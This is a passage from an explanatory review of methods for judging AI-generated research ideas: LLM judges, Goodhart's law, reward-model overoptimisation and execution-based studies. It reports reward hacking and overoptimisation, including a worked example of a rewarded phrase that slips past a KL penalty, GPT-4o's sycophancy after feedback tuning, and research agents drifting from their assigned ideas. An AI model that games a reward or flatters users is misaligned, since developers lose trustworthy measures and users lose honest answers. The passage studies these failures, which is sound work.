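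A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals, Qwen3-Max gave the same verdict on 92.5% of pairs, more than any other judge. Kimi K2 gave the same verdict on only 83.8% but matched the experts more often than Qwen3-Max did. Consistency matters more when a developer uses a judge as a training reward, because the system being trained can learn to exploit a steady bias.

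### Can a judge spot an unsound experiment?

Some researchers have replaced the global score with narrower questions that have clearer answers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs can tell if a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. A proposal can pass even if its hypothesis is dull or turns out to be false.

They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers were confident and agreed on soundness. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 on ICLR's four-point scale and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped those in between. An LLM then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results, and a second check compared the extracted claims with the original text. This left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

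Ho and colleagues gave these to 12 LLMs with two different prompts. The standard prompt described sound and unsound work and asked for a verdict, while the strict one told the LLM to reject a proposal unless the evidence for it was clear. The table gives the results for four of the LLMs and the average of all 12. Each "average" column is the mean of the two percentages before it, and guessing would give 50%.

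| LLM | Unsound rejected, standard | Sound approved, standard | Average, standard | Unsound rejected, strict | Sound approved, strict | Average, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 62.7% | 72.2% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 61.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 98.9% | 52.2% | 87.1% | 25.0% | 56.1% |
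| All 12 | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

With the standard prompt, the LLMs approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals, which Ho and colleagues call an optimism bias. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the LLMs then rejected most of the sound proposals too. The overall average barely changed, so the strict prompt mostly made the LLMs reject more proposals without making them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

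Simple features of the text did about as well. Ho and colleagues sorted the proposals by length alone, with the cutoff halfway between the average lengths of the sound and unsound ones. This rule rejected 58.5% of the unsound proposals and approved 63.3% of the sound ones, an average of 60.9%. They emphasise that it makes different mistakes from the LLMs, since it rejects more sound proposals. Its average is still slightly better than that of the 12 LLMs, though it had the advantage of a cutoff based on the same proposals it sorted.

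Sometimes an LLM identified a flaw and approved the proposal anyway. One proposal described a speech-processing system that would learn from both audio and video but need only one of them in use, so that it would run more efficiently. GPT-5.4 identified the plan's lack of efficiency measurements but still judged the proposal sound.

The soundness labels are imperfect because the ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, and good results may have made a plan look better to them. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The LLMs still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers called unsound.

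The published percentages imply that these researchers agreed with the ICLR labels on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. However, they rejected 50 of the 119 that the ICLR reviewers had considered sound. Perhaps the results had reassured the reviewers, or the researchers were too harsh. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so we can't measure how much they would have disagreed with each other. The researchers averaged about 75% against the ICLR labels, and the best LLM, measured the same way, about 69%. Ho and colleagues caution that their expert labels don't establish a ceiling on human performance.

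### Can a judge check an idea against the literature?

Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ScholarEval*, built a judge that writes a review with citations instead of only a score. To assess soundness, it lists the methods in a proposal, searches for papers that used similar ones and summarises whether those methods worked. To assess contribution, it identifies where the idea might be new, such as its data or theory, and compares the idea with related papers on each point. A review takes about 12 minutes and costs up to $3, compared with $25 for a human review in the Stanford study.

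To test ScholarEval, Moussa and colleagues took 117 ideas from papers in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, and extracted 1,076 points from the papers' reviews. For example, one reviewer had noted that a brain-imaging study of attention lacked a neutral condition as a baseline. Six experts checked the extracted ideas and points. An LLM then scored how well each automated review covered each point, from 1 to 5. ScholarEval averaged 2.77, which was below the middle of the scale but clearly better than the 2.28 averaged by OpenAI Deep Research, a general-purpose tool that searches the web and writes reports.

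This score measures how many of the reviewers' points a judge finds, with no penalty for raising bad ones. It also counts the reviewers' points as correct. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that human reviews "cannot always be considered as ground-truth" and that their system may misjudge a method with no track record in the literature. That is a serious weakness in a judge of new ideas, though they argue that few ideas are entirely new.

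In the ScholarEval study, 18 experts also submitted their own ideas and rated the feedback without knowing which system had written it. They said they would use an average of 2.66 of the papers that ScholarEval cited, compared with 1.09 for OpenAI Deep Research. This is good evidence that researchers find the feedback useful, but a system that gives useful feedback can still judge poorly whether an idea is worth pursuing.

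Ho and colleagues tested that verdict by running ScholarEval on 396 of their proposals. It scores each method out of ten, and they approved a proposal if its average passed a cutoff. With a cutoff of 7, ScholarEval rejected only 2.8% of the unsound proposals. With a cutoff of 8, it rejected 34.3% of the unsound proposals and approved 73.3% of the sound ones, for an average of 53.8%. The strict prompt, with no literature search, averaged 58.0% on the same proposals. ScholarEval did better than the strict prompt on the measure Ho and colleagues prefer, which also depends on the mix of sound and unsound proposals.

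Both projects also kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes the contested ideas where a good judge would be most useful. It also doesn't correct mistakes that all the reviewers made.

A few of the checks don't depend on opinion. Moussa and colleagues tested whether the links in each review led to real papers. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote reviews without searching, at least 13.9% of its links did not lead to real papers, while all of ScholarEval's did. Ho and colleagues planted flaws in 100 sound proposals by swapping the datasets and measures for ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The planted flaws were blatant, so this shows only that GPT-5.4 can catch a gross mismatch. But the same method could test for subtler mistakes, such as a missing comparison or test data leaking into training, without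 expert ratings.

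## What happens when ratings become the thing a system is optimised for?

Developers also use ratings, and judges that imitate them, to decide which ideas a system puts forward and to train the system. Optimising for a weak rating usually improves the ideas a little, but the ratings go up much faster than the quality. The improvement can disappear if a few ideas get scores that are far too high, because a long enough search will find those ideas.

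### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, and these often occur together.

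Regressional Goodhart happens because every rating is partly luck, so picking the highest-rated ideas also tends to pick the luckiest ones. Si and colleagues' choice of five rounds for their tournament is a small example, because five rounds gave the largest gap in review scores between the ten highest-ranked conference papers and the ten lowest. The gap was 0.97 points after three rounds, 0.95 after four, 1.73 after five and 1.30 after six. With only ten papers at each end, some of that 1.73 was probably luck, so the ranker probably separates good papers from bad ones less well than the figure suggests.

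Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range stops holding outside it. In proposals that people write, more detail often means the writer has thought harder. A system that optimises for detail could produce forty-page plans, where extra detail may have nothing to do with careful thought.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a measure without changing the underlying quality that made it a good sign. Researchers who know a field well can usually name the closest earlier papers, so citations correlate with expertise. A developer who instructs an LLM to add five citations to every proposal might get better ratings for the same research.

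Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. If a funding agency ranked applications using an LLM judge that anyone could run, applicants could write a hundred versions of each proposal and submit the one with the highest score. The agency would end up funding the applicants who searched hardest for a high-scoring version.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, disputes these categories. It argues that the regressional kind isn't what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. The point about the regressional kind matters in practice because, when the errors are pure luck, the ratings remain as closely related to quality as they were before. Choosing by them still helps, though less than the scores suggest, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

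### The best of 4,000 ideas

Suppose that a program writes 4,000 different ideas and experts rate them all. Ratings and true quality both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.2. A good approximation for the highest of $n$ draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average, comes from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on extreme values:

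$$E_n \approx \left(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

For 4,000 ideas, this gives 3.62. Only a fraction of that lead reflects quality, and the fraction is the correlation, so the top-rated idea's expected quality is

$$0.2 \times 3.62 \approx 0.72$$

standard deviations above average. That is better than about three-quarters of the pile. The best idea in the pile would be about 3.6 standard deviations above average, so choosing by ratings gets a fifth of the possible gain. There is also about a 23% chance that the top-rated idea is worse than average.

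Even so, a rating this weak is worth using if it is easy to obtain, since an idea picked at random has an expected quality of zero on this scale. The table shows how the result changes with the number of ideas and the strength of the correlation.

| Distinct ideas | Rating of the top-rated idea | Its expected quality if the correlation is 0.2 | Its expected quality if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
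| 10 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.88 | 1.32 |

Only about 200 of the Stanford program's ideas on each topic were distinct, so the second row fits the program better. A developer with 200 distinct ideas would gain more by raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 than by increasing the number of distinct ideas to 4,000.

The top-rated idea is also unlikely to be the best one when there are many ideas. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide to these calculations, points out that if two measures are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same item ranks first on both shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

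*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, calls the regressional kind the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Anyone who knows that the correlation is 0.2 can multiply every lead by 0.2 and avoid disappointment. But if all the ratings are equally reliable, this lowers expectations for the top-rated idea without changing which idea comes top. The correction can change the order only when some ratings are more reliable than others, for example because some ideas had ten reviewers and others had two.

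The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption and may be too high. When people carried out the Stanford ideas, the correlation between ratings and outcomes was about 0.02, with wide uncertainty. At 0.02, the top-rated of 4,000 ideas would be only 0.07 standard deviations better than average. If the true correlation were negative, selecting by ratings would favour worse ideas, and selecting from a larger number would make the result worse still.

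### When more searching makes the result worse

The calculation also assumed that the errors in the ratings follow a bell curve. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 promises a spectacular result for a reason that reviewers can't check on paper, and that they overrate every such idea by five standard deviations. Everything else stays the same.

A pile of 200 ideas has an 18% chance of containing at least one of these, so the winner is usually an ordinary idea, and the winner's expected quality is about 0.45. A pile of 4,000 almost certainly contains several, and one of them nearly always wins, so the winner's expected quality is only about 0.2. Searching through twenty times as many ideas cuts the gain by more than half.

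Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. They write the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A bell curve falls faster than that, so it is light-tailed. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

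$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

An idea can get a very high score either because it is extraordinary or because it is ordinary and its rating has a very large error. If such errors are more common than extraordinary ideas, then as the score needed for selection rises, nearly all the selected ideas are ordinary and their average value falls back to the average of all the ideas. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, the expected value of the selected ideas keeps rising for as long as there are better ideas to find.

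El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post, uses the result to advise optimising gently if the error is heavy-tailed and going "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed. The advice for light-tailed error depends on the error being independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably untrue in practice. Suppose that reviewers rate exceptional ideas perfectly but make large, normally distributed errors on ideas within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go to ordinary ideas with lucky reviews, and the winner's expected quality is never more than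 one standard deviation above average, however many ideas are searched. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) is an attempt to formalise the law without assuming independence.

A review form with a fixed scale offers some protection. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result, and the Stanford form limits scores to 10. A 10 would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average overall score for the program's own picks. This limits how far an overrated idea could score above the others, but it could still tie with the best of them. Elo ratings and many learned reward models have no such cap.

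### A loophole in the criteria

A system can improve its score without improving its research, even when reviewers make no errors. The Stanford reviewers' overall scores correlated far more strongly with excitement (0.85) than with feasibility (0.10). The criteria also overlap (novelty and excitement had a correlation of 0.72, for example), so the figures for each criterion partly repeat the same opinion.

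A standard regression based on the published correlations gives weights of 0.54 for excitement, 0.26 for novelty, 0.22 for expected effectiveness and 0.08 for feasibility. Together, the four criteria explain about 80% of the variation in overall scores. Because all the scores have similar spreads, a one-point change in a criterion changes the overall score by roughly that criterion's weight. If a proposal's feasibility fell from 7 to 3, its overall score would fall by only about 0.3 points, and 0.6 points of extra excitement would make up the difference. A system optimised for the overall score would therefore lose few points by proposing something that nobody can do.

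The loophole does little harm if a program only picks from a fixed set of ideas. The correlation between feasibility and the overall score is slightly positive but close to zero, so the ideas with the best overall scores should be about as feasible as the rest. Training is riskier because it changes what the system writes. A system could learn to make its proposals more ambitious at the expense of feasibility, since that trade raises the overall score.

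The weights probably understate how much reviewers care about feasibility. The Stanford proposals were mostly for cheap, feasible projects, so most reviewers never had to judge an impossible plan. They might well reject one outright. But a system could still make its proposals much less feasible before reviewers rejected them, and some of the AI proposals already relied on work that was too expensive for the people who carried them out.

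### Tuning to scientists who change their minds

A developer could try to close the loophole by learning the weights from scientists. Zhang, Wang and Chen did this at Duke University (*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 2025), then asked the same scientists to rate ideas again to see whether the gains lasted.

Zhang, Wang and Chen recruited 63 researchers, including 21 faculty members, from six departments ranging from biomedical engineering to sociology. For each researcher, GPT-4o wrote 100 ideas by combining the researcher's recent work, or that of a matching faculty member, with a highly cited paper from the same department or a different one. An LLM evaluator scored the ideas on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and combined the scores using weights that Zhang, Wang and Chen had chosen. The researcher then rated six of the top ideas on the same criteria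 and gave each an overall score from 0 to 10.

Each researcher also rated a seventh idea, a human one taken from a recent published paper close to their field and rewritten in the same format as the AI ideas. They rated it again in the second wave, a median of 23 days later, without having been told that an idea would repeat. Because the idea was the same, any change in its score had to come from the researcher.

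Between the waves, Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted the evaluator using the first-wave ratings of 41 faculty members. They corrected its score on each criterion to match the human scores, then fitted new weights to predict the overall ratings. The adjusted evaluator chose six ideas from the same 100 for the second wave, so the tuning changed which ideas researchers saw but not the model that wrote them.

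The original weights were a poor match for how researchers judged ideas overall. Half the total went to originality and "paradigm relatedness", which is how far an idea breaks with accepted approaches. When Zhang, Wang and Chen worked out what the researchers' overall scores depended on, they found that paradigm relatedness had almost no weight. Clarity counted for more than originality, and implementability, which is close to feasibility, counted for a fair amount. These weights did not change significantly between the waves. A system could still exploit them by making a proposal clearer without improving the idea.

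The overall scores were much less stable than the weights. The test–retest correlation between people's first and second scores for the repeated idea was 0.59 (interval 0.35 to 0.76). By the study's calculation, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. Some of the 0.59 probably also comes from generous raters staying generous, which is little evidence that a person would rank the same ideas in the same order twice.

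On average, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave than in the first, but the repeated idea also rose, by 0.44 points. When Zhang, Wang and Chen subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea from their change on the AI ideas, the apparent gain from the tuning became an average loss of 0.16 points. They conclude that the improvement was temporary and came from drift in the researchers' standards.

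The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The drift of 0.44 was not statistically significant (p = 0.121, interval −0.12 to 1.01), and became so only under some ways of removing outliers. Subtracting it also adds a lot of noise, because each researcher's correction rests on a single idea. The interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both a substantial loss and a gain larger than the raw 0.29.

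The study also had no comparison group of researchers who got a second set of ideas chosen with the old weights, so nobody knows how such ideas would have scored in the second wave. The correction works only if researchers' opinions of AI ideas drifted in the same way as their opinions of a published human idea.

The published figures give a reason to doubt that. On average, 2.78 of each researcher's six AI ideas appeared in both waves. The ideas that appeared in only one wave accounted for a raw improvement of 0.57 points, compared with 0.29 for all six. So the change in the AI ideas that researchers saw twice was roughly

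$$\frac{6 \times 0.29 - 3.22 \times 0.57}{2.78} \approx -0.03$$

This is only approximate, because the number of repeats differed between researchers. If it is about right, ratings of the repeated AI ideas didn't drift, and the tuned ideas may have scored about half a point higher than the ones they replaced. A separate test, in which 24 researchers rated all seven ideas twice, also found a rise of only 0.13 points, which was not significant.

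This suggests that the study is better evidence of how noisy one person's ratings are than of drift cancelling out a gain, though it doesn't show that the tuning worked. Even a lasting gain would only have been a gain in ratings, since nobody carried out the ideas.

The remedies that Zhang, Wang and Chen propose make sense either way. They recommend that anyone who tunes a system to ratings should:

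- report how consistently the same people rate the same ideas
- include repeated ideas in every round
- test whether gains last over several rounds
- model changes in people's standards directly, including the time between ratings

They also suggest a future study with second-wave ideas that are tuned, untuned or deliberately tuned in the wrong direction, which would supply the missing comparison. Repeating more than one idea per person would help too, but they repeated only one to keep the survey to 20 or 30 minutes.

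### From choosing ideas to training on ratings

Choosing from a set of generated ideas can only find ones the system already produces. Reinforcement learning instead gives each output a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People can't score millions of outputs, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict them. Much chatbot training works this way.

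In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an influential early study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a learned reward. They needed to know the true score of every output, so they used one fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against an imitation, the true score first rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation. The study shows how a learned reward can diverge from the judgments it was trained on, but because a model replaced the human raters, it cannot show how far human judgments diverge from real quality.

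Developers' usual safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. With a reward $U$, the model $\pi$ that results from training is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how different the two models' outputs are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

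Suppose proposals normally get a reward of about 1, but the reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 to any that contain a certain phrase. The original model uses the phrase once in a million proposals. If training raises that to one in a hundred, the average reward rises from about 1 to about 11, while the KL divergence is less than 0.1. If the model used the phrase every time, the divergence would be 13.8. Because 99% of the proposals are the same as before, the KL penalty is small and the proposals are no better.

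Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have errors like this. They looked at how two models scored thousands of texts, some random strings and some written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly followed a bell curve, although one set of results for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that would get extreme rewards, but found only modest rewards on texts the chatbot would almost never write. The two models therefore don't seem to have the catastrophic problem, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may be different.

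Milder failures do happen. Zhang, Wang and Chen cite GPT-4o, which became excessively agreeable in 2025 after OpenAI updated it using user feedback, and which OpenAI then overcorrected. People like being agreed with, so the bias was in the ratings themselves, and even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have learned it.

### Reward models for research ideas

Researchers have begun to build reward models for scientific taste. In the August 2026 version of their large survey, now called *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the surveyed scientists' preferences between AI hypotheses. The trained model outperformed leading LLMs by up to 27% and exceeded the agreement between reviewers, though a model with little noise in its judgments can exceed that agreement without being especially good.

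Training on scientists' preferences fixes one problem with ordinary LLM judges, which Bao and colleagues found strongly favoured LLM-written hypotheses for novelty and gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high scores. Using such a judge as a reward would train a system to write like an LLM. But the scientists preferred familiar hypotheses, so a system optimised for their ratings would probably become more cautious. One optimised for the Stanford reviewers' overall scores would probably become more daring, and neither change would mean that the system had become better at research.

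Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, use reinforcement learning to train a system to write proposals. They warn that scoring each proposal with a single rubric risks reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Instead, they divide the work between three agents, each with its own reward. One looks for a shared weakness in existing methods, another looks for a solution to a similar problem in a different field, and the third writes the proposal.

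The reward combines several measures to reduce the incentive to game any one of them. An LLM judge's opinion of the work on its own merits, including its feasibility, makes up about 28% of the total. Agreement with a real paper on the same problem makes up another 28%, and overlap between the two papers' citations makes up a further 28%. The remaining 15% is for following the rules, such as using the right format. The agent gets nothing for the first three parts if its work fails a set of basic checks.

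This design makes some tricks harder. A proposal full of exciting but empty promises might get a high rating from the judge, but it would be unlikely to match a real paper's method and citations. The drawback is that the system gets less reward for a good idea that differs from the published one.

On 277 test problems, the trained system scored 14.0% higher than the best open-source rival using the same underlying model, mostly because of better novelty scores. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 running in Anthropic's own agent software by 5.9%. But all these scores came from a judge based on Qwen3.6-27B, the same model that Liu, Tao and colleagues had trained. They acknowledge that LLM judges can favour their own style of writing, and report checking their measures with other judges and with human annotation. The training reward and the final test also overlap, since both include specificity and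 some measure of whether the plan is feasible.

Some of the 14% could therefore reflect a better fit to the judge's preferences, as happens in the early stages of overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could see the true score start to fall because they had one to compare with the reward. A similar check for research proposals would require people to carry out ideas from several points in training, to see whether the results improved along with the reward.

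## Are the results of carrying ideas out a better yardstick?

Carrying out an idea gives better evidence than a rating does about whether the method works, if there is a good test of success. It is weaker evidence of who had the better idea, because the result also depends on the skill and time of whoever did the work. It is also expensive. With human researchers, detecting a moderate difference between AI and human ideas would take about 126 finished projects and $360,000 before computing costs. Programs can now run experiments for far less, but mostly on problems where a short experiment produces a single number.

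### What counts as a result

The most objective kind of result is a score that a computer calculates the same way for every entry. In Zhang and colleagues' MLRC-Bench, AI agents try to improve on existing methods in seven machine-learning competitions. Each agent picks its best version using practice data, and a hidden test then scores that version relative to a baseline and a human solution.

Such a score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it does depend on the number of attempts. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past data-science contests. OpenAI's o1-preview reached the standard for a medal in 16.9% of single attempts, but with eight attempts at each contest, it did so at least once in 34.1% of the contests.

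Blind review of the finished paper can give credit for what a metric misses, such as an informative failure. However, it again relies on opinion, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that conference review is a weak measure of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

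In a replication, another team repeats the work to see whether it gets the same result. This can expose lucky runs and coding errors, but dull findings can replicate too. Replication is also rare because someone has to pay for the work twice. Reviewers in the 2025 execution study received each project's code, but with less than an hour per review, they had little time to rerun experiments.

### Separating the idea from the person who carries it out

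Suppose that researcher $j$ carries out idea $i$. A simple model of the result is

$$y_{ij} = q_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the idea, $s_j$ is the skill of the researcher, and $e_{ij}$ is luck, including the whims of the reviewers. If only one researcher works on each idea, $q$ and $s$ always appear added together, and extra reviewers can't separate them. The 2025 reviewers largely agreed on which methods had worked, but a second researcher might still have got a different result from the same idea.

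Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, so neither group was more likely to get the more skilled researchers. With only 43 people, though, the groups could still differ considerably by chance. The researchers who finished AI ideas had a median of 11 papers and 118 citations, compared with 5 papers and 36 citations for those who finished human ideas, although the averages were closer. More experience should have helped the AI ideas, so this difference probably doesn't explain why they did worse.

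A later experiment shows that results can depend heavily on who carries out an idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write ideas for improving the training of a small LLM. When Claude also wrote the code, 84% of its ideas produced a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. A study that used only GPT-5 would have recorded many workable ideas as failures.

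Skill probably also matters more for some ideas than for others. Almost anyone can carry out a small change to an existing method, while an ambitious plan may fail unless the researcher can fix problems along the way. Results would therefore understate the value of ambitious ideas even if ideas were assigned to researchers at random. Giving each idea to several researchers would show how much the outcome depends on the person, but the 2025 study had the resources for only one researcher per idea.

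### What it costs to pay people

In the 2025 study, carrying out an idea cost about $2,660 in pay. Each finished project then received about 4.2 reviews at $50 each, which added $210. The total was about $2,870 per idea, or $123,000 for all 43, excluding computing, recruiting and any work by people who dropped out.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

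$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

ideas in each group, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the projects' average scores. For effectiveness, that standard deviation was about 1.6 points in the 2025 study. The table assumes the same pay and the same dropout rate, with 43 of every 66 recruits finishing.

| Real difference, in standard deviations | Difference in effectiveness score | Ideas needed in total | People to recruit | Cost before computing |
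|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 points | 50 | about 75 | $144,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 points | 126 | about 195 | $362,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 points | 350 | about 540 | $1,005,000 |

A study with 19 human and 24 AI ideas would detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers often call moderate, only about a third of the time. It isn't surprising, then, that the final scores in 2025 did not differ significantly. Detecting a moderate difference reliably would cost $362,000, enough to pay for more than 14,000 reviews of proposals at $25 each.

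Having two researchers carry out each idea would nearly double the cost per idea. As with reviews, to compare groups, the money is better spent on more ideas, and to judge a single idea, it is better spent on repeat attempts.

### Letting a program run the experiments

Si and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. An LLM writes ten versions of the code change and corrects any that don't fit into the existing code, and the program runs the first version that fits. Code can fit without doing what the idea describes, so this step doesn't guarantee that the program tests the idea as written.

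They tried the program on two problems. The first was to train a small language model from scratch as quickly as possible. The second was to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for teaching mathematics to an existing small model. An LLM proposed 50 to 80 ideas per round for about ten rounds. After the first round, some ideas were variations on earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and the rest were new.

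| | Mathematics accuracy (higher is better) | Time to train from scratch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best AI idea | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The choice of human baseline matters as much for results as it does for ratings. The best human result in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course, and the AI system did slightly better. The best training time came from a public competition where people had been improving the code for a long time, and the AI system's time was about nine times as long.

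It is also hard to say how much of the 69.4% comes from a good idea. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler method than GRPO worked better in this set-up, then kept it and tuned the settings. Of its ideas for this problem, 41% only changed settings. Another idea, adjusting problem difficulty as the model improved, reached 64.0%. But it also called for "the proven hyper-parameters", meaning settings that had already worked, so the score doesn't show whether adjusting the difficulty helped.

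A program can produce more than a fixed metric. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had a research agent run small experiments and write a short report on each idea. They wanted to test their own method of generating ideas, which breaks 16,068 papers about LLMs into 273 recurring components, then looks for combinations that fit together but that existing researchers seem unlikely to think of.

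The agent received 40 ideas, ten each from the new generator, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and random combinations. It finished 38 reports, and both failures were random combinations. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs, with the sources of the ideas hidden. On a scale from 0 (bottom of the ranking) to 1 (top), the new generator's ideas averaged 0.63, Claude's 0.57, Gemini's 0.50 and the random ones 0.30. With ten ideas per source, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.13, so only the random ideas were clearly worse than the generator's.

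These results are still opinions, even though they were formed after experiments were run. Artiles and colleagues checked the LLM judge against 50 experts on ten pairs of reports. It agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. As with proposals, a judge that agrees with experts may share their biases.

The agent also changed the ideas as it worked. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but eight of its ten reports were. When Artiles and colleagues compared each report with all 40 starting ideas, the report was closer to a different idea than to its own in 13 of 38 cases. Si and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by forbidding changes to the proposed method. Without such a rule, a good report may be weak evidence that the agent started from a good idea.

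### AI methods against ideas from 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI and human ideas on the same tests. The tests covered ten ways that LLMs misbehave, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could see each other's methods and scores.

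The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

Chen and colleagues calculated this for three to five safety tests and took the geometric mean, which is zero if any one of the tests shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

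The 30 human-written ideas came from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas themselves and ran each one with three random seeds.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities.

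This is strong evidence that the agents can find methods that work, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods on each problem, while the researchers supplied about four. If the two groups' ideas were equally good on average, with scores on a bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0, so the agents would win easily just by having more attempts. They could also learn from each result, while the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

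Chen and colleagues ran another experiment that gives better evidence about the ideas. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas, with instructions to implement the idea faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only after a fair try. Another 30 runs chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores, which suggests that the starting idea matters little when an agent can test and revise it dozens of times. Human ideas may still be useful, because the other runs could find similar ideas in the same literature. They also report no equivalence test, so either set could have a modest advantage.

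Low cost is a large part of the appeal of using agents. An agent costs about $4 an hour in LLM use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the GPUs. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on one idea cost up to $1,200 before anyone tested it.

### Good starting ideas, rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research with no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent, which had six days and $3,000 of LLM use to write a paper. One question was about controlling the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model for analysing tables. Researchers who had written the submissions then graded the agents' work.

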